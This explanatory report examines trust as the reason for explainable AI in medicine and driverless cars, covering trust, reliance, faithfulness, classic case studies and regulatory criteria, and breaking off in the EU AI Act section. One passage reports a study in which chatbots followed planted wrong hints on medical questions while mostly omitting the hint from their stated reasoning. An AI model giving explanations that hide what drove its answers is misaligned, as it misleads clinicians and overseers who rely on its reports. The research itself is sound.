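# Trust as the reason for explainable AI in medicine and self-driving cars

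## What do trust, reliance and explanation mean here?

Explainable AI is a family of methods that give people an understandable account of why an AI system produced an output. Interest in these methods grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, when the most accurate AI systems had become too complicated for anyone to follow. Researchers most often justify the work by saying that people need to be able to trust a system that can hurt them, and that explanations should make this possible. The standard examples are medicine and self-driving cars, where a program can miss a cancer on a chest scan or steer a car into a pedestrian.

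Whether trust is a good reason for explainable AI depends on what "trust" and "explanation" mean. People use "trust" to mean a feeling, a way of behaving, and sometimes a quality of the machine. "Explanation" can mean anything from a column of numbers to a page of prose.

### Learned models and black boxes

Older medical software often followed rules that a person had written. A learned model gets its rules from data instead, so nobody has to write one for what a tumour looks like. Developers collect examples, say 100,000 chest X-rays with a radiologist's verdict on each, and run a training procedure that gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the verdicts as often as possible.

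In a deep network these numbers, known as weights, are arranged in many layers. The first layer takes the brightness of the pixels, multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces a score, such as 0.87 for "tumour". Anyone with the file can check each multiplication, but this does not give a reason for the score, because there are millions or billions of multiplications and few single weights stand for anything a doctor would recognise. Engineers call such a model a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. A model is also a black box to outsiders if a company keeps it secret, but publishing it would not make it less complex.

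### Kinds of explanation

One approach is to use a model that people can read instead of a black box. A small decision tree for chest pain might split patients by whether a blood marker of heart damage is high, then by whether the heart tracing looks abnormal, and give a risk at the end of each branch. A doctor can work through it by hand. But a simple tree does little for a layperson who doesn't know what good reasoning about the problem looks like, as Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*.

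Other methods leave the black box alone and explain it from outside. Some assign each input a feature weight, a number for how much it mattered. The method LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula that imitates the model near that case. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. The inputs are the players, and the payout is the gap between this patient's output and the average output. Each input's share is the average change it makes when it joins the others, taken over every order of joining. Suppose a model gives the average patient a 10% risk of sepsis and this patient 34%. SHAP might credit 15 of the 24 extra points to a blood test, 6 to heart rate and 3 to age. Such numbers show which inputs moved the output, but not what connection the model has learned between them and the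 disease, a limit that Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*

A heat map colours the parts of an image, such as a chest X-ray, that mattered most to the output according to the method. A counterfactual explanation describes a difference that would have changed the output, for example that the car would not have braked if the pedestrian had stood two metres further from the kerb. A system can also show similar cases from its training data, such as five skin lesions that resemble the one on the screen, each with its confirmed diagnosis.

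Written reasoning is the newest kind of explanation in wide use. A chatbot that answers a medical question usually also writes out steps leading to the answer. Similarly, some driving models, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images, write text about the scene and output a path for the car. The text reads like a person's account of their own thinking, so people can use it easily but can also misjudge it.

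### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people. It can be one without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing rationale, and assumes the rationale is how the model reached its prediction. A doctor reading a model's fluent explanation of a scan faces much the same risk.

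People can't tell whether an explanation accurately describes how a model works just by looking at it, because anyone who needs the explanation doesn't understand the model well enough to check it. Testing whether the explanation helps users make better decisions doesn't show that it is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random meaningful words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these maps, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct outputs, but they would learn nothing true about how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that when a model's makers call it "inherently interpretable", someone still has to verify that claim.

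To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers therefore change the input and observe the output. If they erase the region that a heat map marks as decisive and the output stays the same, the map was probably wrong. Afolabi and colleagues tested written reasoning in a similar way. They gave three chatbots from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the researchers added a hint that named a wrong option, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases. In a separate test, the researchers removed one reasoning step at a time and reran the question, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The hint test is stronger evidence,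 because an explanation that omits what changed the answer is plainly incomplete. In the removal test, an answer could stay the same because the remaining steps were enough to reach it.

A model can answer correctly and still give an unfaithful explanation. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that, on clinical questions, correct answers often came with less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones. Researchers also lack an agreed measure of faithfulness. Tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

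### Trust and trustworthiness

The most influential definition of trust in this field comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, because one expects that party to do something important to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Trust is therefore needed only when a person has something to lose. Vulnerability also distinguishes trust from prediction. Employees may be able to predict that their boss will punish anyone who brings bad news, but they are unwilling to make themselves vulnerable by bringing it.

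Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that make a party worth trusting. Ability is skill in a particular area, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, and integrity is sticking to principles that person accepts. But they wrote about parties that people see as acting of their own will, and an AI that reads medical scans has no goodwill towards anyone. In *Trust in AI*, Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues conclude that benevolence and honesty matter less for AI because it lacks intentions, and that trust in it depends heavily on how able it seems.

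In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) adapted all three qualities to machines. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and the agent may be a machine. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, meaning whether its inner workings suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning whether people are using the automation for what its designers intended. In this scheme, explanations mainly give information about process. A car's crash record gives information about performance, which someone might reasonably care about more.

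Whereas trust is in the person, trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system that make trusting it a good idea, whether or not anyone does. A system is always trustworthy for a particular job. A lane-keeping system, for example, may deserve trust on a motorway but none in a town centre. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe this using a contract, a statement of exactly what the person expects the system to do. They show why the contract matters with a model that seems useless because it is right only half the time. If an explanation shows that the model does well on one group of cases and badly on another, people can use it for the first group, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

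### Reliance, calibration and warrant

A person relies on a system when they follow its advice or leave the task to it. Lee and See separate this behaviour from the attitude of trust, because other things also affect what people do. A radiologist may trust a tool but be too busy to open it, and a nurse may distrust an alarm but respond because hospital rules require it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people who take advice from AI and concludes that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the right advice.

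Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both are older than modern AI. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

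Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system performs. For automated driving, *The more you know* (2019) describes the ideal as an exact match between a user's trust and the car's capabilities and performance. Lee and See add that trust should be fine-grained, varying between a system's functions and from one moment to the next. A driver whose trust matches the car's average performance can still trust it far too much or too little at roadworks.

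Jacovi, Miller and colleagues consider a person's trust in a system warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse without telling them, and measuring again. If their trust doesn't change, it wasn't a response to the system's quality. Someone who trusts excellent scan-reading software because its screen looks expensive has the right amount of trust by luck, and will keep it when an update makes the software worse. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise says that appropriate trust need not be warranted.

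If a system cannot do its job, the right response is distrust. An explanation that exposes a flaw and makes a doctor ignore the output has worked, even though trust has gone down. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, go further and argue that trust and distrust are separate attitudes that a person can hold at once. Their reasoning is that a general reluctance to rely would prevent over-reliance only by also making people reject good advice. What people need is an ability to spot reasons not to rely in the particular case. A driver can let the car steer and still watch the road for trouble. The practical point is sound, but the psychology behind it is less secure: Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested the two-attitude view. (Lee and See use "distrust" differently,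 for any trust that falls short of what the system deserves.)

### One hundred scans

Suppose an AI labels 100 scans "tumour" or "no tumour" and is right on 80 of them. A human reader sees each label and accepts or rejects it. There are only two labels, so a reader who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one.

| Reader | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Correct responses |
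|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 70%, regardless of quality | 56 | 14 | 6 | 62 |
| Accepts 90%, regardless of quality | 72 | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts selectively | 76 | 4 | 16 | 92 |

When acceptance rises from 70% to 90%, the reader gives 12 more correct responses, and a company that measured only acceptance would see an improvement. But the reader also accepts 18 wrong labels instead of 14, and would do better still by accepting every label without looking at the scans. The selective reader accepts only 80 labels but responds correctly in 92 cases, compared with 68 for someone who accepts 80 labels at random. Increasing trust is therefore a different goal from helping people place it well, and a method can achieve one while undermining the other.

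People who follow an AI's advice equally often can differ widely in how accurate their decisions are. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people accept two-thirds of its advice, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, as Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) calculate in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. In their pilot study, 121 people decided on loan applications. When the screen also showed the expected financial result of each choice, participants tended to follow the AI more often, particularly when it was wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) therefore treat reliance and decision quality separately in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.

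The terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" can mislead because both can seem to fit the same reader. The reader who accepts 90% of the AI's labels scores below the AI alone and would gain by accepting more, which looks like under-reliance. Yet 18 of this reader's 26 mistakes come from accepting wrong labels, which looks like over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this contradiction in published experiments and proposes separating the loss caused by accepting too often or too seldom from the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. A reader who could always tell right labels from wrong ones, but still had to accept 90, would respond correctly in 90 cases. So 10 of the 26 mistakes are due to the acceptance rate and 16 to poor discernment.

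That is a simplified version of their method. Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal reasoner who has only the information available in the experiment, not with perfection. They also define the level of reliance as

Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own first answer),

which leaves out every case where the two agreed from the start. A radiologist who would have said "tumour" anyway has not relied on anything. Discernment is also the skill that *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) puts at the centre of good AI-assisted decisions: knowing when to rely on an output and when to override it.

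### Who has to trust what

The scan example has a single reader. Real systems have several audiences, who depend on different things and can check different things.

| Who | What they depend on | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The output is right for this patient | The scan, the history, their own judgement |
| Patient | The clinician and the tool together reach the right decision | Usually little beyond what the clinician tells them |
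| Hospital | The tool works on its own patients and machines | Local results over time |
| Medical regulator | The maker's evidence of safety is sound | Trial data, documents, incident reports |
| Supervising driver | The car copes with the next stretch of road, or warns in time | The road and the dashboard |
| Passenger in a driverless car | The car completes the whole trip safely | The ride itself and any display |
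| Pedestrian | The car has detected them and will stop | The car's movement |
| Road regulator | The car is safe enough for public roads | Test results and crash records |

Not all of these people trust in the sense Mayer and colleagues defined. A pedestrian is vulnerable to the car without having agreed to be, and a patient may not know that the hospital uses AI. Regulators mostly judge trustworthiness, which they can do without being at risk themselves. Others may then trust the system because they trust the regulator's judgement.

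Peters and Visser call medical diagnosis high-stakes without defining the term. In this report, a setting is high-stakes when a wrong output can kill or seriously harm someone and people may not catch the error in time to undo it. A missed tumour can grow for months before anyone looks again, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres in a second, leaving little time to correct a mistake. Some errors in these settings are also more serious than others. The table of scans counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each, but no oncologist would consider them equally serious.

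Jacovi, Miller and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because the participants have nothing to lose. Much of the evidence comes from people outside the clinic. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and almost half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise.

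## Why is trust the reason given for explaining AI in medicine and driving?

People who say that AI must explain itself so that others can trust it may mean either of two things. Some worry that people will refuse to use AI that could help them. Their reasoning, the adoption argument, goes like this:

1. AI systems could prevent deaths in hospitals and on the roads, but only if people use them.
2. People will not use a system that can hurt them unless they trust it.
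3. People trust a system more if it explains its outputs.
4. So developers should make AI systems explain their outputs, or people will lose the benefits.

Others worry that people will use AI that they should avoid. They rely on the warrant argument:

1. People should trust a system with their health or safety only if they have good reason to expect it to do what they need.
2. High test scores are not always a good enough reason, because they can hide faults.
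3. A faithful explanation can expose some of these faults to someone who knows what good reasoning about the problem looks like.
4. So people who have to decide whether to trust such a system should have explanations as well as test scores.

An explanation that makes radiologists abandon a faulty scan-reading tool is a failure on the adoption argument and a success on the warrant argument.

The second and third premises of the adoption argument predict how people behave, so experiments can test them. The warrant argument works only if explanations are faithful and someone recognises a fault when they see it. Even if all its premises are true, the warrant argument shows only that explanations are useful evidence. People might still have good reason to trust a system without explanations.

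### What doctors asked for in 1980

The adoption argument is older than modern machine learning. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on treating serious infections. It worked from rules that people had written, and it could display the rules behind its advice. But it never went into routine clinical use, and researchers in the field wanted to know what would make doctors accept such programs.

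For *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians about computer programs that give medical advice, though not about MYCIN, the program Shortliffe had developed. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They gave the highest average rating, 1.42, to a program's ability to explain its decisions about diagnosis and treatment. "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" came second to last, at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

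The survey doesn't quite support this. Doctors gave perfection a low rating, but they don't expect it from human consultants either, and no item asked them to choose between a more accurate program and one that explained itself. The survey also asked doctors what they wanted without observing them use a real program. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 came from a group of 149 doctors at or near Stanford, 41% of whom replied.

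Teach and Shortliffe also recommended that programs justify their advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". A persuasive explanation helps adoption whether or not the advice is good, so adoption alone is a poor guide to designing explanations.

### The asthma rule

The best-known example behind the warrant argument comes from a US project of the mid-1990s. Its researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler formula that gives each input a single weight. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5.)

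One of the less accurate systems produced rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, but asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule matched the data, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

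The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with the networks. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They went ahead with logistic regression instead, in which they could find the weight for asthma and change it.

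Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. It computes

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. Adding 1 to the total multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. The model has 46 single features and 10 pairs, so a doctor can look at each part separately. It reached an AUC of 0.858, while the best of the less readable methods in the comparison reached 0.849.

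This model also treated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The last two patterns had gone unnoticed in the original project and may have the same cause as the asthma pattern. An expert can repair the model by deleting a curve or redrawing it.

Ordinary testing would not have caught the asthma problem. Developers usually test a model on patients kept out of the training data, but here those patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that rated people with asthma as low-risk would have scored well for doing so. This strongly supports the premise that a model can score well on tests and still have faults.

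The next premise, that explanations can expose such faults, has narrower support. People found the asthma fault by reading the model itself, not an outside explanation of a black box, and they already knew that asthma was dangerous. They are less likely to catch a fault when they have no firm expectation. For instance, the 2015 model's age curve jumps at about 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether this was because doctors treat the very old differently or was an artefact of the model.

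### Huskies, wolves and snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, applied both arguments to machine learning in general. It opens with the adoption argument, that people will not use a model they do not trust, but its experiments are about exposing bad models.

In one example, a model sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the held-out test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with religion. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the model on web pages about the same subjects, it was right only 57.3% of the time. A second version, trained after they had removed many of the misleading words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone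 choosing by the original test score would have picked the model that did worse on the web pages. People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, could generally pick the better model after comparing explanations of the two.

In the more famous experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever it detected snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

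At this point, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations that marked which parts of each picture had led to the classifier's answer. Afterwards, only 3 trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

So explanations reduced trust in a model that didn't deserve it, as the warrant argument predicts. But the experiment was small, and no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. It also had no good classifier, so it can't show whether the students had become better at telling good models from bad ones or just more suspicious. Later authors have overstated the result. Ribeiro and colleagues built the classifier to fail, and it was a simple one that used features from a deep network. Yet Samek and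 Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite the experiment as showing that current deep networks tell wolves from huskies mainly by snow.

Trust was also an official goal of the largest early research programme on explainable AI. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the programme in 2016 and wanted users to understand and "appropriately trust" AI systems, a goal that more trust alone would not have met.

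### Why medicine and driving are the standard examples

High stakes alone do not create a need for explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) point out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that aircraft collision avoidance systems work without giving explanations. They think explanations are unnecessary if errors have no serious consequences, or if engineers have studied a problem and tested solutions so thoroughly that people trust the system even though it is imperfect.

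"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that explanations become necessary when nobody can fully write down what a system should do or list everything that needs testing. The paper calls this incompleteness and distinguishes it from uncertainty. Engineers may be uncertain where a missile is but can calculate how uncertain they are, whereas nobody can list every situation in which a partly self-driving car might fail. In medicine, a program might choose treatments that lower cholesterol but that patients won't keep taking, because its designers left that out of its goal.

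Driving and medicine are natural examples because they combine this problem with the risk of serious harm. But if engineers came to understand and test self-driving cars as well as they do collision-avoidance systems, Doshi-Velez and Kim would have less reason to ask for explanations.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects that researchers promise trust without defining it. If trust is confidence that a model will perform well, sufficient accuracy should be enough and explanations are pointless. If trust means feeling at ease with a model, understanding it might help, but that feeling may serve no useful purpose. This is a serious problem for the adoption argument, because its supporters rarely say how feeling at ease with a bad system would benefit anyone.

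Lipton suggests another meaning of trust that can answer the objection to the warrant argument. Trust can be confidence that a model will do well at the real task in real conditions, when these differ from the ones in training. The pneumonia models predicted deaths under the care that patients were already getting, but hospitals wanted to know who needed that care. A model could therefore predict deaths accurately and still be dangerous to use for deciding whom to treat.

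Samek and Müller apply the argument to both medicine and driving. They accept that a translation app or a phone camera can do without explanations, because its mistakes do little harm. In diagnosis, they want an AI to explain its findings in detail, as a radiologist does in a report. They consider explanations even more important in driving, where the AI makes the decisions, because people need to verify that it isn't a "Clever Hans", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the questioner's reactions. Researchers have since found many models that use similar misleading cues.

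Samek and Müller add that an explanation usually makes patients feel better even if they know too little medicine to check it. Comforting patients this way may be considerate, but it doesn't make their trust warranted, because an explanation they can't check could comfort them just as much if the diagnosis were wrong.

### What people trust, and why

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues deal with the missing definition by requiring every claim about trust to specify a contract, meaning what the person expects of the system. A hospital might expect a scan-reading tool to find tumours, work equally well for men and women, and keep images private. A heat map of one patient's lung may help show whether the tool finds tumours, but it can't show whether the tool keeps images private.

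They then distinguish intrinsic trust, which is warranted by a system's reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which is warranted by its behaviour. People may trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies for her diagnosis, or because she has a long record of being right. To have intrinsic trust in an AI, a person has to understand how it actually reached its output and find that this matches their idea of good reasoning. An unfaithful explanation doesn't provide that understanding, however convincing it is. Even with a faithful explanation, a passenger who has no idea how a car ought to judge a gap in traffic can't tell whether the car reasoned well.

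Extrinsic trust comes from evidence such as clinical trials and crash records. It is only as reliable as the tests behind it, so someone has to show that the tests match the conditions in which people will use the system. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues note that an expert can do this checking for everyone else.

They use these distinctions to revise the usual claim that explanations increase trust. In their version, explanations should make a system more trustworthy, increase trust in a trustworthy system, or increase distrust in an untrustworthy one, always for a stated contract. This is close to the warrant argument but supports little of the adoption argument, because it treats more trust as good only when the system is trustworthy.

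Some philosophers would say "trust" is the wrong word. Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone from merely relying on a thing. By "rely" she meant an attitude, not a behaviour. People rely on a stool to hold their weight, but the stool cannot betray them because it has no intentions. On this view, nobody can trust a scan-reading program or a car.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues reply that people do treat AI systems as if they had intentions, so mere reliance doesn't describe their attitude well. This explains how people behave, but it doesn't show that they are right. A simpler answer is that the warrant argument doesn't need the word "trust". People should not rely on a system without good reason, and test scores can hide faults that explanations may expose. The objection does correct the mistaken idea that a car can betray its passengers. A car cannot owe them anything, so anyone who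 feels betrayed after a crash should direct that feeling at the people who built, sold or approved it.

A more practical objection is that designers should only make systems trustworthy, and trust will follow. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) answers that it won't, because other things also affect whether people trust a system, and they may reject a good one or accept a bad one. This is true. A tool that finds more cancers doesn't help patients if radiologists ignore it. But this only justifies helping people see how good the system is, not raising their trust by other means.

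### When explanations could increase trust in medical AI

The most detailed attempt to say when explanations would increase trust in medical AI comes from two philosophers, Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*. They understand trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. Explainability fosters trust, they propose, only if it meets two conditions:

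1. It helps justify the belief that the AI is trustworthy, and is part of what causes that belief.
2. Because of this belief, the person monitors the AI less, and is right to do so.

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations meet either condition for a doctor who uses an AI. An explanation of one output doesn't show how often the AI is right, and a doctor who studies explanations to catch errors is monitoring the AI more closely. Developers can use explanations to find and fix faults before a hospital gets the AI, but they must then test the repaired version. The doctor's trust should depend on those tests.

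The patient is in a different position and has to trust a doctor and an AI working together. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancer. The AI is more accurate on average than doctors with the same experience, so the dermatologist hesitates to overrule it. A heat map then shows that the AI's answer depended mostly on pixels far from the lesion, and the dermatologist ignores the answer. If doctors can catch errors this way, rather than trusting the AI fully, explanations make the pair more reliable and give patients better reason to trust it.

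Their doubts about the doctor's trust depend heavily on defining trust as not monitoring. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, which is more common in this field, a person can trust another party whether or not they can monitor it. A doctor who has checked hundreds of explanations and found few faults can then reasonably trust the AI more while continuing to check.

Ferrario and Loi also say that testing can establish how reliable an AI is without explanations. They are right that a black box that has succeeded on many varied cases usually deserves more confidence than a readable model that has had little testing. But in the asthma case, testing the model on thousands more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the fault, because those patients would have received the same care.

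Ferrario and Loi's argument about patients is stronger, but it assumes that the heat map is faithful and that doctors overrule the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right. They reason from first principles, so they can't say how often either assumption holds, and they call for experiments to find out.

### From the doctor to the passenger

A doctor who doubts an AI's advice can look at the scan again, ask a colleague or order another test. A passenger in a driverless car has no such options. If the car pulls out in front of a lorry, an on-screen explanation comes too late to help the passenger accept or reject that decision, though it might affect whether they take another trip. Someone supervising a partly automated car can take over, but may have only a second or two to do so.

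A passenger alone in a driverless car also has no one in the doctor's role. Patients can trust an imperfect AI partly because a doctor may catch its mistakes. So Samek and Müller's claim that explanations matter even more where AI makes the decisions is true only for people who can examine the system before or after the journey.

Those people are mainly engineers and regulators, who have time to investigate. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of what to look for range from a specific fault, such as a set of sensor readings that makes the car drift 10 centimetres off the road, to a general property, such as driving safely in cities. Explanations might also help engineers and regulators find out which mistakes a car makes, which Lipton argues matters as well as how many it makes. If a car fails only where a human driver would fail too, people lose nothing by giving up control. But if it sometimes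 misses a pedestrian any driver would have seen, a human supervisor could prevent some crashes, even if the car crashes less often overall.

The warrant argument therefore applies to driverless cars, but it gives passengers little reason to want explanations for themselves. They need good reason to believe that competent people have examined the car and that it has a good safety record. The adoption argument applies to passengers directly, since a company can't run a taxi service if nobody will get in. The doctors whom Teach and Shortliffe surveyed were more willing to accept programs that helped them than programs that took over their work, and a driverless car takes over all of the driver's work. A driverless taxi company therefore has a strong incentive to show passengers whatever calms them, and passengers have almost no way to tell whether what they see is accurate.

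## Which criteria must a trusted system satisfy, and who sets them?

Patients and passengers can rarely examine an AI system themselves, so they depend on others to decide what a good system must do and to check that it does. Researchers, expert panels and standards bodies have listed criteria, and legislators have made some of them legal duties. Most of the lists include explanation, but the law requires it much less often and relies mainly on documents and test results.

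### Five lists of criteria

Doshi-Velez and Kim gave an early list of criteria in 2017: fairness, privacy, reliability and robustness, causality, usability and trust. By causality they mean that a change that alters the model's prediction would have the predicted effect in the real world. They left explanation off the list because they see it as a way to check the criteria on it. Where researchers have precise definitions, as they do for some kinds of fairness and privacy, they can make progress without explanations.

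Two public bodies later set criteria for AI in general. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI listed seven requirements in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed seven characteristics in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Both documents are voluntary. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), a guideline for medical AI written by 117 experts in 50 countries, is also voluntary and has six principles. The *BMJ* published it in 2025.

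The last list comes from 18 experts who compared five uses of AI in health care, including reading X-rays and allocating resources. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) reports what they thought supported trust in all five.

| Criterion | Doshi-Velez and Kim | EU expert group | NIST | *FUTURE-AI* | Starke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
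| Reliability | Reliability, robustness | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Robustness; universality | Accuracy; outside validation |
| Fairness | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness | Checks for bias |
| Explanation or openness | A way to check the rest | Transparency | Explainable and interpretable | Explainability | Transparency |
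| Usability or human control | Usability | Human agency and oversight | – | Usability | – |
| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | – | – |
| Accountability | – | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Traceability | Access for auditors |
| Other | Causality; trust | Societal and environmental well-being | – | – | – |

Reliability and fairness appear in all five lists, although the names differ. "Universality" in *FUTURE-AI*, for example, means that a tool also works outside the hospital where its developers built it. The groups knew each other's work and drew on similar people, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Of the 18 experts on the health panel, 16 worked in Europe, and the organisers recruited people who already studied trust in AI. Starke and colleagues acknowledge that the panel had no patients or nurses.

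### What explanation contributes

Explanation matters most for justifiability, reliability, fairness and usability. None of the lists has an item called justifiability, but it is much of what people want from transparency and accountability. A patient who asks why a hospital refused a treatment wants reasons, so the explanation is itself the requirement. For reliability and fairness, an explanation is only a way of checking. A hospital can also measure both directly, and a tool could pass every measurement without explaining anything. Usability applies to the explanation as well as the system, because an explanation doesn't help a nurse who has no time to read it.

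Explanations contribute less to the remaining criteria. They can't show that a company stores scans securely, and accountability depends on which people answer for a mistake. Trust is an attitude of the user, so it doesn't belong on a list of requirements for a system. Starke and colleagues warn that marketing could raise trust without improving a tool, and they want hospitals to focus on using AI in a trustworthy way.

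Even when an explanation is a good check, it doesn't settle whether to trust the system. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) says an interpretable model gives people "clarity, not a guarantee", in the form of an argument for or against trusting it.

The importance of each criterion also depends on how people use the system. One of the panel's cases is a program that sorts chest X-rays into normal and possibly abnormal. It reports on the normal ones without a radiologist and sends the rest to a doctor. In a test on about 10,000 Finnish X-rays, it flagged 99.8% of the abnormal scans but cleared only 36.4% of the normal ones. A heat map of a cleared scan would be pointless if nobody looked at it. Patients whose scans are cleared need the program to detect abnormal scans as reliably at their own hospital as it did in the test. For the flagged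 scans, a radiologist can compare an explanation with the image.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest law on the subject. Most of its duties concern two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I lists product-safety laws, including those for medical devices. AI covered by those laws is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and if an outside body must assess that product before sale. Most diagnostic software meets both conditions.

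Three articles cover most of what a hospital would learn about such a system:

- **Transparency (Article 13).** The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires makers to design systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Makers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known risks and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. They have to describe any features that help explain an output only "where applicable".
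- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, according to the copy of the article that activeMind.legal, a law firm, publishes.
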